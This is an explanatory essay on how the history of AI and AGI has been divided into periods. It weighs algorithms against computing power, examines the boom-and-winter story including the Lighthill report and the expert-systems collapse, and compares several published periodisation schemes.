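# Periods in the development of artificial general intelligence: algorithms, computing infrastructure and the forecasting of the next phase

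## What is being divided into periods, and what do "algorithm" and "infrastructure" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as using language or proving theorems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, rather than the ability only to play chess, for example. Definitions of AGI differ, and some researchers have tried to replace them with a score. Fortune (2026) described one attempt, in which a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety split general intelligence into ten domains, taken from a psychological model of human abilities, and tested existing systems on them. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored highest, at 57%. A looser term, general-purpose AI, covers systems that people can use for many tasks, whether or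 not those systems count as AGI.

The field of AI is about seventy years old, and most accounts divide its history into named periods, a practice called periodisation. One popular division is between algorithms and infrastructure. On this account, new methods drove progress in one period and computing power drove it in the next. Whether that is true matters for forecasting. Next year's data centres are a fair guide to next year's AI if computing power drove the last decade's progress, but a poor one if ideas did. Both "algorithm" and "infrastructure" cover more than they seem to, though, and a small example helps to show how.

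### A small neural network

A small neural network can sort images of handwritten digits. Each image is 8 by 8 pixels, so the network takes in 64 numbers. These go to a middle layer of 32 units, or neurons, which connect to 10 outputs, one for each digit. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the results, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Because every unit connects to all the units in the next layer, the network has 64 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 2,368 weights. These start out random, so the outputs are useless at first.

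Training is the search for better weights. The computer runs an image through the network and compares the ten outputs with the right answer. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. With 1,000 labelled images and 50 passes through them, this happens 50,000 times. Inference is the use of the finished network to produce an answer for a new image, without changing the weights.

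The labelled images are the data. The algorithm, in the strict sense, is the exact step-by-step procedure for adjusting the weights, but people who write about periods in AI usually stretch the word to take in the layout of the network as well. Compute is the amount of calculation, and its usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication or one addition. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures how fast a machine is.) Running one image through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or about 4,700 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs roughly double that on top. One round of training therefore comes to about six FLOP per weight, and the whole run to

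6 × 2,368 × 50,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁸ FLOP.

A laptop that does ten billion operations a second would finish in under a tenth of a second. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. The same laptop would need about 300 million years to complete one of these runs. Infrastructure means the chips, data centres, electricity, networks between machines and money that make such runs feasible.

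Training happens once, while inference happens every time somebody uses the network, so the compute used for inference keeps growing. Once people have sent the digit network 150,000 images, inference has used as much compute as training did. The two amounts therefore have separate names, training compute and inference compute.

Suppose someone finds a better rule for adjusting the weights, and the network reaches the same accuracy after 10 passes instead of 50. Training then takes a fifth of the compute. Algorithmic progress is this kind of fall, over time, in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The old rule would need five times the compute to match the new one, so the new rule has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Removing mislabelled images might also save some passes, and many published estimates of algorithmic progress include such gains from better data.

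In practice, algorithms and infrastructure are hard to separate. Finding a better algorithm probably involves trying many others first, and every trial uses compute. Some algorithms also matter mainly because they suit the hardware. Google researchers proposed the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh described its appeal as a simple way to train networks more effectively on many processors at once. The transformer can be classed as an advance in algorithms or in the use of infrastructure, and that choice may change how the history is divided into periods.

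Even before AI was a field, researchers were arguing over whether algorithms or infrastructure held them back. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave AI its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain. However, they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines. They had a point in the case of the digit network, because a mid-1950s computer running a few thousand operations a second could have trained it in a few days if it had enough memory and anyone had known the procedure. But no procedure would have let them train a modern language model on such a computer.

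For several decades, most AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by rules that people wrote. A symbolic digit reader might have one rule that a closed loop above a straight stroke makes a 9, and another for a 9 written with a hook. The approach worked best where experts could put their knowledge into words. XCON, which turned customers' orders for the computer maker DEC into manufacturing configurations, started with 480 rules, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column in the same magazine. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. An engineer could trace a mistake in such a system to the rules that produced it. In the neural network, the knowledge is spread over 2,368 weights, none of which means much alone, and nobody writes a rule for a 9. Older literature calls the neural-network approach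 connectionist. Deep learning is its present form, with many layers and far more data.

### What a period label can claim

Calling the 1970s and 1980s the symbolic period may mean only that most researchers used symbolic methods. Citation counts can test that claim, and they support it. Haigh's *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an analysis in which connectionist work was prominent through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, then drew far fewer citations than symbolic work for two decades. The label can also mean that symbolic methods produced the progress of the time. Counting can't settle that claim, because it depends on what would have happened without those methods.

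A period's label can correctly describe the typical research of the time and still mislead readers about which research mattered most later. The effort that led to deep learning began in the 1980s, in the middle of the symbolic period. Its researchers worked under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, because "AI" had come to stand for the symbolic approach. So the typical AI research of 1985 was not the research that mattered most thirty years later.

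"The age of compute" has a different problem, because AI needed the fastest computers in the earlier period too. Haigh's table comparing the AI of the twentieth century with that of the twenty-first lists this need for both. The table does show a change in funding, from governments to investors. AI researchers of the 1960s already wanted the biggest and most expensive machines they could get. McCarthy argued for huge central facilities that would supply computing the way power stations supply electricity, an idea that failed then but was realized with cloud computing. A claim that compute separates the two periods therefore has to be about how much was used, or how much improvement a given increase produced, and either version needs measurements.

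Dividing AI's history into periods also depends on hindsight. Newell (1983), a founder of symbolic AI, observed that a history built on events works best when people already know which concepts won, because the historian can trace their ancestry backwards. In a field as young as AI, "critical events do not declare themselves so clearly". When Newell wrote that, symbolic AI looked like the winner. *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), the introduction to a journal issue, remarked that historians had only recently begun to give AI sustained attention, and warned that focusing on technical systems alone can hide the wider developments that AI belongs to.

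### The general aim

The founders of AI aimed for general intelligence from the start. McCarthy and colleagues proposed to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They based this on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, expected that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations (quoted in Haigh, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM). McCarthy (2004) recalled that all the early workers aimed for human-level intelligence, and that AI "as an industrial technology with limited goals" appeared in the 1970s.

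Researchers retreated partly for technical reasons. A general-purpose reasoning program had to search through possible sequences of steps, and outside toy problems there were too many for any computer to search with the time and memory available. Researchers also found that even parsing a sentence could require a vast amount of background knowledge. They therefore worked on narrower problems. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, conversed in English only about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Expert systems such as XCON each worked in a single specialty.

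According to Haigh, textbooks then dropped the goal of human-like intelligence, once the early predictions had become embarrassing. In his 1977 textbook, Patrick Winston described the goals of AI as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich defined the field as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, did better, and recommended this definition because it avoided philosophy.

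Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the same shift from general-purpose programs to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one area. He thought the field was about to turn back towards programs of general competence that would use the specialised ones as tools. In a 1998 lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that many had redefined AI in ways that excluded the human-level goal, because progress was slow and there was demand to exploit what researchers already had.

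The aim probably disappeared less than textbooks suggest, because textbooks are good evidence of what professors would publicly endorse but weaker evidence of why people entered the field. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks human-level intelligence is what drew most researchers to the field in its first sixty years. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1983, also had a very general ambition. It was an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading, and by Haigh's account an industrial consortium put more than $500 million into it.

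The aim returned to open discussion under a new name, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recounts this in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, and adds that he learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

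"General" has several meanings, which the linguist Emily Bender (2026) separates in *Artificial Intelligence*. The digit network illustrates the differences. The network generalises if it can sort handwriting from outside its training set. Its training procedure is general if it also works on recordings of spoken digits, although the resulting network will recognise only spoken digits. Both fall far short of a learning algorithm as flexible as a person, which some researchers want to build and Bender considers damaging to pursue.

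Bender also argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. Haigh agrees at least that the technologies given that name have little technical continuity, and on the page for his *AI History Project* he calls this a real challenge for anyone telling the history of AI. Bender further claims that the systems people call AI are all separate and purpose-built. That describes chess and protein-folding programs well enough but large language models poorly, since people use one trained model to translate, write code and answer questions about law.

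A history of AGI therefore divides into different periods from a history of AI. The expert systems boom of the 1980s and the landmark defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue are central to a history of AI, but they look more like detours in a history of AGI, since the techniques that mastered chess had little relevance to other tasks. A history of AGI can also follow either the declared aim or the techniques behind today's general-purpose systems. The aim dates from 1955, faded in the 1970s and returned around 2002. The techniques kept developing in the intervening years, in neural-network research that mostly went by other names.

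### Chronology, 1956 to 2026

- 1956: Researchers meet at Dartmouth College for the summer project on artificial intelligence.
- 1966: Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, a conversational program.
- 1971: Terry Winograd completes the thesis on SHRDLU.
- 1983: The US defence research agency DARPA starts its Strategic Computing Initiative.
- 1997: Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov at chess.
- 2012: The neural network AlexNet wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest.
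- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer design.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2024: OpenAI releases o1, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.
- 2025: Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.
- 2026: Google DeepMind publishes a paper on measuring progress towards AGI.

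## Where does the story of booms and winters come from, and does it hold?

The most familiar scheme divides AI's history by funding and enthusiasm. Booms began in the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s, and each of the first two was followed by an "AI winter", a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fell sharply. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. By 2024, Wikipedia had moved the end of the second to 2000.

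AI researchers still use the scheme to think about the present. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) retells the two-winter story to draw lessons for the boom in large language models. Researchers in Japan tend to count booms instead of winters. Yutaka Matsuo, for example, wrote in 2015 that a third boom was under way. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) uses Matsuo's three booms in a history of AI in the United States. Thomas Haigh accepts only one of the two winters but argues that it lasted much longer.

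| Account | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2014 | 1974–1980 | 1987–1993 |
| Wikipedia, 2024 | 1974–1980 | 1987–2000 |
| Senator | mid-1970s to 1980 | late 1980s to mid-1990s |
| Garvey | early 1970s to early 1980s | about 1990 until at least 1997 |
| Haigh, in Communications of the ACM | none | late 1980s to about 2010 |

Everyone puts the start of the second winter within a few years of 1987, but their dates for its end differ by almost two decades, mostly because they look at different evidence.

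Garvey thinks promises drove the first cycle. He treats a promise as a kind of action, because it commits the speaker to a future course and persuades others to act on it. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later DARPA), began funding AI on a large scale after researchers made ambitious promises. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, for example, promised that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that researchers who had delivered less than they promised felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Eventually, Moravec said, ARPA decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

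Overpromising can't be the whole explanation, because it was common throughout computing. As Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM, people made equally rash predictions in those years about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing, and the machines eventually surpassed them. AI's promises did more damage because its methods didn't catch up with them.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

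James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, gave the best-known account of why they didn't. He spent two months reading about AI and corresponding with people in and around the field, then reported to Britain's Science Research Council. The Council published his survey, with comments from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill split AI into three kinds of work. Advanced automation aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading typed characters. Brain modelling used computers to test theories in psychology and neurobiology. Lighthill thought both had made respectable progress, though much less than researchers had hoped. The third kind, which he called building robots, included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks on a table. Its supporters said it linked automation to brain modelling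 and made AI a single field. Lighthill found its results so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. A program with ten options at every step must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further in the same time. He wrote that in theorem proving the explosion had the effect of "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The programs that did work, such as DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds, contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject.

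Lighthill's report is better evidence of what the funders wanted than of the state of AI, because its independence is doubtful. The AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing the Council to buy them a DEC-10, the computer that most US researchers used, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the Council worried about the cost. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concluded from Lighthill's papers that the Council had steered him at the outset. Haigh goes further and says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. According to *Lighthill 17 years on*, the Council's own computing committee had already reviewed the subject before the Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, privately commissioned Lighthill.

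It does seem to have had consequences in Britain. The overview accompanying the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another major programme until 1982. In a letter from that year, which Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed instead that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

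The American evidence is more mixed. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, out of concern that the armed forces had too much power over universities. Under its director George Heilmeier, the agency also took a narrower view of what was useful to the military, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*. The agency ended a five-year programme on understanding continuous speech. But Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, said in 1984 that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact", though he had not been at the agency at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him. The clearest American collapse was in machine translation, after a critical report in 1966, during what most accounts treat as the first boom.

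Haigh looked for a winter in the wider field and found none. SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, roughly twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, close to the end of what should have been the worst years, it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. Membership grew about 19% a year before the report and more than 20% a year after it. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words in a large collection of English texts. The frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" levelled off for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

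Haigh attributes the mismatch to whose recollections shaped the story. ARPA's large contracts went to a handful of laboratories, above all at MIT and Stanford. Any cuts hurt most there, and researchers from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. At the international AI conference of 1977, which had nearly 1,000 registrants, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy or people in Simon's line of students.

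These numbers are good evidence that interest in AI didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that AI was thriving. Computing as a whole was growing fast: American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM. That is also about 20% a year, so SIGART may simply have grown with the number of computer scientists (although the ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978). Word counts have a different weakness, since a book that attacks AI uses the phrase as often as one that praises it. Neither measure tracks funding, and a person could join SIGART without having a grant.

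Moravec's memories and Haigh's figures can both be right, because a few laboratories could lose large contracts while many smaller groups formed elsewhere. If a winter requires both money and belief to fall sharply, Britain probably had one from 1973 until the early 1980s. In the United States, some of the most prominent laboratories had their funding cut while the field as a whole grew. Settling the matter would take a year-by-year total of AI funding across agencies and countries, and neither Haigh nor Garvey offers one.

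### Expert systems and the Japanese threat

The boom of the 1980s is much less disputed. Its main product was the expert system, a program meant to match a specialist in one narrow area. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, was its chief promoter. Lighthill had observed that programs succeeded when they held a lot of knowledge about one problem, and Feigenbaum made that the basis of an industry.

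An expert system combines a set of rules, such as one saying that a computer with a certain number of disk drives needs a second power supply, with an inference engine, a general program that finds the rules that apply to a case and chains them together until it reaches a conclusion. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Because the inference engine contained no subject knowledge, companies could sell it separately as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own rules. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules would equal a professional's judgement.

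To raise money, Feigenbaum relied on what Garvey calls threats. After the disappointments of the 1960s, promises from AI researchers counted for little in Washington, but fear of Japanese industry was strong. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. In an invited speech at the launch in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published a book that presented the project as a bid to dominate the world economy, although the project concentrated on basic research and had no plans for commercial products.

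The campaign worked. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, and DARPA followed with its Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain committed $500 million to its Alvey programme, and Europe committed $1.5 billion to ESPRIT. Senator estimated that private and corporate interest brought in about a billion dollars in 1985 alone. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, noted at the time that Simon and Newell had said in 1958 that they were close to what the Japanese were now promising.

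Garvey's account explains the start of this boom better than its end. The documents show that Feigenbaum raised the alarm and governments responded within months, but the end had more to do with how the products performed.

### The 1984 panel and the collapse

The term "AI winter" goes back at least to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session with a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its autonomous vehicles didn't move, Japan would abandon both the Fifth Generation and computing, every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, funding would vanish, and everyone would rename their projects. McDermott thought even a milder version of this was unlikely. He said that "some"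 already called it the AI winter, so he probably didn't coin the phrase.

Wikipedia credits the warning to Roger Schank and Minsky and says both had lived through the winter of the 1970s. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky wasn't. The panellists discussed an AI winter as something that might happen and didn't describe the 1970s as an earlier one. That fits Haigh's suspicion that the idea of a first winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history.

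The panellists disagreed about what would follow if AI disappointed people. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON for DEC, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. Ohlander expected a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold and might rise. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. Schank was more worried because large companies were setting up AI groups in which many people had read a book or two but had no training in the field. When those groups failed to deliver, he said, company presidents would complain to officials far above ARPA.

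Schank came closest. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the market for expert systems failed mainly because most companies couldn't develop the skills to use them. The systems were supposed to replace experts but needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff looking after its internal systems. Senator adds other causes. Expert systems became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered, and they couldn't learn. Shells sold badly because the expensive part was collecting the knowledge, which the customer still had to do. Even a good system often handled only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time.

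Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, with equally bold claims and similar startups, but relational databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Since the hype was roughly the same for both, the comparison suggests that a technology can survive an overexcited market if customers can run it.

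Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it, which is broadly right but overstates the damage. DARPA did abandon its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and investors did turn away from AI startups. Companies did rename the technology, too: in the 1990s they went on automating decisions with coded rules but called it business logic. A manager from a Fortune 50 company had told the 1984 panel that the company's own group was already trying to drop the term "AI". But some of the best-known startups survived for years. By Senator's account, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, and Teknowledge lasted until at least 2007. The Fifth Generation project ran on into the 1990s. Universities kept their AI courses and professors, though grants became harder to win.

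### Inside the second winter

According to Haigh, the second winter lasted two decades. His figures show that by 2010 printed references to AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak and were still falling. No one won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for AI between 1995 and 2010. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Garvey dates the start of the thaw to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Conference attendance was still falling then, so the victory evidently did little to enlarge the field.

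These measures track the name "AI" more closely than the research itself. As the previous section explained, neural-network researchers mostly used other names for their work. Their own conference began in 1987, the year the winter supposedly set in, and by the 2010s that conference was much larger than the main AI meeting. A count of papers on pattern recognition or machine learning might show no winter.

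Haigh calls AI in this period more pluralistic, because a loss of faith in the dominant approach made room for others. At MIT, Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, as insects do, without planning first. In 1988, Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as linked probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. Earlier symbolic programs had mostly treated statements as either true or false. From 1995, a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig taught students around the world the probabilistic approach.

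Speech recognition changed even more. Researchers in symbolic AI believed that a machine had to understand a sentence to transcribe it reliably. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek instead trained a statistical model to guess each word from the ones around it. The group needed enormous amounts of text, which was hard to find before the web. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust charges. By 1984 the system worked with a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe took a night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

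Neural networks followed a similar path. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to adjust the weights in a network with several layers, which removed the main objection to the earlier single-layer machines. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 its system went into commercial cheque-processing machines. Lighthill had thought in 1972 that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach. So the label "winter" reflects the decline of one family of methods and leaves out the growth of the family that replaced it.

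The story of booms and winters also describes only some countries. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, found that AI research took off there just as it was contracting in the United States. A group of computer scientists, several of whom had returned from American universities in 1985, founded the country's first AI association. They had seen the American disappointments and warned against inflated expectations from the start. The government was spreading computers across the country, but using one required some English and a keyboard. During the democracy movement of the 1980s, many Koreans wanted technology that served the whole population.

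The researchers therefore set out to make computers read handwritten Hangul, the Korean script. Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into compact blocks, so many characters look alike. Existing methods did badly, and the researchers turned to neural networks, with money from government and industry. In 1994 South Korea hosted the first International Conference on Neural Information Processing, where people from twenty countries presented 300 papers.

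Shin's publication figures are a looser measure, because they count Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence" and so presumably include some ordinary neuroscience. But the conferences, the funding and the research programme are enough to show that the second winter was not worldwide. The Korean case also fits badly with the idea that disappointment in one place discourages the whole field. The Koreans knew about the American failures and took them as a reason to be careful about what they promised, but they went ahead with the research.

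### Money, methods and machines

Periods based on funding do not directly show whether algorithms or computers drove progress. Their boundaries mark changes in what sponsors were willing to pay for, and those changes had different causes. In the 1960s programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, which faster machines did little to overcome. In the 1980s the obstacle was the labour of writing and maintaining rules. Both were mainly problems of method, so the two busts give some support to the view that AI was short of ideas in those years.

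Haigh lists the need for large, expensive computers among the reasons early AI depended so heavily on a few government agencies, and the dispute that produced Lighthill's report was partly about buying one. Yet computers kept getting cheaper while AI funding rose and fell. Falling prices even helped to end part of the expert-systems industry. Several companies sold costly workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, and Senator describes how general-purpose workstations with far more customers overtook them. Cheaper computing also made statistical speech recognition practical. When DARPA gave up on Strategic Computing, it moved the money to high-performance numerical computing, which neural networks would later depend on.

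Computing power depends much more on funding in the current boom than it did in the 1980s. A large share of the money then paid for people who interviewed experts and wrote rules. Now a large share pays for chips and data centres, and Senator cites an estimate of over $252 billion in corporate AI investment for 2024. A fall in funding would now reduce the compute available for training as well as the number of researchers, whereas in 1987 it had little effect on compute.

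## Which schemes divide the history by algorithms, computing power and data?

Some schemes divide AI's history by algorithms, computing power, data or human knowledge rather than by funding. The most explicit is in *AI Generations* (Wu, You and Du, 2025), by three engineers at the University of Florida. It starts with an age of algorithms, from the 1950s to the early 2010s, when data and computing power mattered less. Computing power became the most important factor around 2012, when AlexNet showed how much a neural network could gain from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Since 2024, they argue, the main obstacle has been specialised, high-quality data, such as medical records or realistic simulations for training robots.

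Alongside these phases, Wu and colleagues sort AI systems into four generations by what the systems do. Information AI (1.0) classifies and predicts. Agentic AI (2.0) pursues goals in software, and physical AI (3.0) controls robots and vehicles. Conscious AI (4.0) would set its own goals and might be self-aware. They call this generation speculative, but describe the language models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as an early prototype of it because, they say, the models keep learning and improving themselves. This claim is doubtful, since the weights of DeepSeek's published models stay fixed during use, like those of other language models.

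The generations don't line up with the phases. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, appears in the compute phase as one of several systems still confined to "an essentially informational context", and again as a pioneer of agentic AI. Other writers use the same version numbers differently. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) used "AI 2.0" for AI reshaped by the internet, sensor networks and big data. In *From Chatbots to Co‐Scientists*, Liu and Peltz (2026) use "AI 4.0" for systems that propose new scientific hypotheses, without suggesting that these systems are conscious.

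In a September 2018 announcement of a $2 billion research campaign, DARPA (2018) described three waves of AI: handcrafted knowledge, which began in the 1960s; statistical learning, which began in the 1990s; and "contextual adaptation", which was still to come. Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, summarized them as describe, recognize and explain. The waves overlap. Arati Prabhakar, an earlier director of the agency, noted in the slides *Powerful But Limited* that handcrafted knowledge was still advancing and solving hard problems.

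The third wave was a list of what DARPA wanted to fund, and statistical learning has since achieved some of it. In 2018 the agency complained that the training of existing systems "must cover every eventuality". Two years later OpenAI's GPT-3, built by statistical learning on a very large scale, could attempt a new task from a written description and a few examples, without further training.

In *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020), Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University in China and two colleagues distinguish generations of AI by what each one uses. The first, symbolic AI, used knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The second, neural networks, replaced knowledge with data. The third, which they hope to build, would combine all four. They want to bring knowledge back because deep learning is fragile. In one of their tests, an image network recognised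 a photograph of the Alps with 94% confidence. After they altered the picture too slightly for a person to notice, the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

Zhang lists algorithms and computing power for both symbolic AI and neural networks, but adds knowledge for symbolic AI and data for neural networks. Deep Blue, his example of symbolic AI, drew on 700,000 games played by chess masters and had about 6,000 adjustable settings, which its builders tuned in practice games with masters. It could check 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo, his example of neural networks, ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs.

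Thomas Haigh's table in Communications of the ACM leads to much the same conclusion. AI needed the fastest computers in both the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, but its knowledge used to come from rules that people wrote and now comes from large amounts of data. Its results are also used outside the laboratory far more often now. Haigh doesn't say what caused the change.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) has the most elaborate scheme. It borrows a theory from evolutionary biology in which species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. It divides the history into five eras, with names such as Paleozoic and Mesozoic, and the current era into four epochs. A dominant type of method defines each era, and a sudden innovation or collapse ends it.

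| Scheme | Dates | Driver or defining feature | Opening event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1950s–2010s | Algorithms | Turing's paper on machine thinking (1950) |
| | About 2012–2024 | Computing power | AlexNet (2012) |
| | 2024 onwards | Data | None |
| DARPA | 1960s–1980s | Handcrafted knowledge | None |
| | 1990s onwards | Statistical learning | None |
| | "Emerging" in 2018 | Contextual adaptation | None |
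| Zhang and colleagues | 1956–1980s | Knowledge, with algorithms and computing power | Birth of the field (1956) |
| | 1990s onwards | Data, with algorithms and computing power | None |
| | Future | All four | None |
| Haigh, in Communications of the ACM | 1970s–1990s | Symbolic methods, government money | None |
| | 21st century | Neural networks, investors' money | None |
| Baciak and colleagues | 1943–1956 | Early theory of computing and neurons | None |
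| | 1956–1986 | Symbolic AI | Dartmouth workshop (1956) |
| | 1986–2012 | Statistical methods | Collapse of expert systems |
| | 2012–2017 | Deep learning | AlexNet (2012) |
| | 2017 onwards | Generative AI | Transformer (2017) |

Different schemes can give the same year different labels. The year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, 1997, falls in the age of algorithms by Wu's dates, the statistical-learning wave by DARPA's and the Mesozoic by Baciak's. Zhang and colleagues treat that match as the moment when symbolic AI finally mastered a large and complex problem, although by their dates the rise of neural networks had begun several years earlier.

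The schemes also label 2024 differently. Wu and colleagues start their data phase that year, while Baciak and colleagues start an epoch of AI agents in September, with OpenAI's o1. In October, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2024) asked Zhang how China could advance AI despite a bottleneck in computing power. US export controls limited China's supply of advanced chips, so a Florida engineer and a Beijing computer scientist could reasonably disagree about which input was scarcest.

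Some of the boundaries also look questionable. Baciak and colleagues end the symbolic era in 1986 with the collapse of expert systems, but expert systems collapsed only towards the end of the decade. The date fits the 1986 work on training networks with several layers much better.

They also offer a formula for detecting a boundary. If pᵢ is the share of all AI use that goes to system i, the entropy

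H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

measures how evenly people spread their use. It is 0 when one system has all of it and about 2.3 when ten systems have a tenth each. A new period begins when H rises faster than some critical rate. Baciak and colleagues leave the calibration of this test to future work, so it doesn't yet support any of their dates. It would also miss an obvious kind of turning point. If one new system took over a market that ten had shared, H would fall, and the formula would register nothing.

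### What "driven by" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "driven". Saying that compute drove a period can mean that it was the scarcest input, that it grew fastest, or that more of it would have helped most. These are often not all true of the same period.

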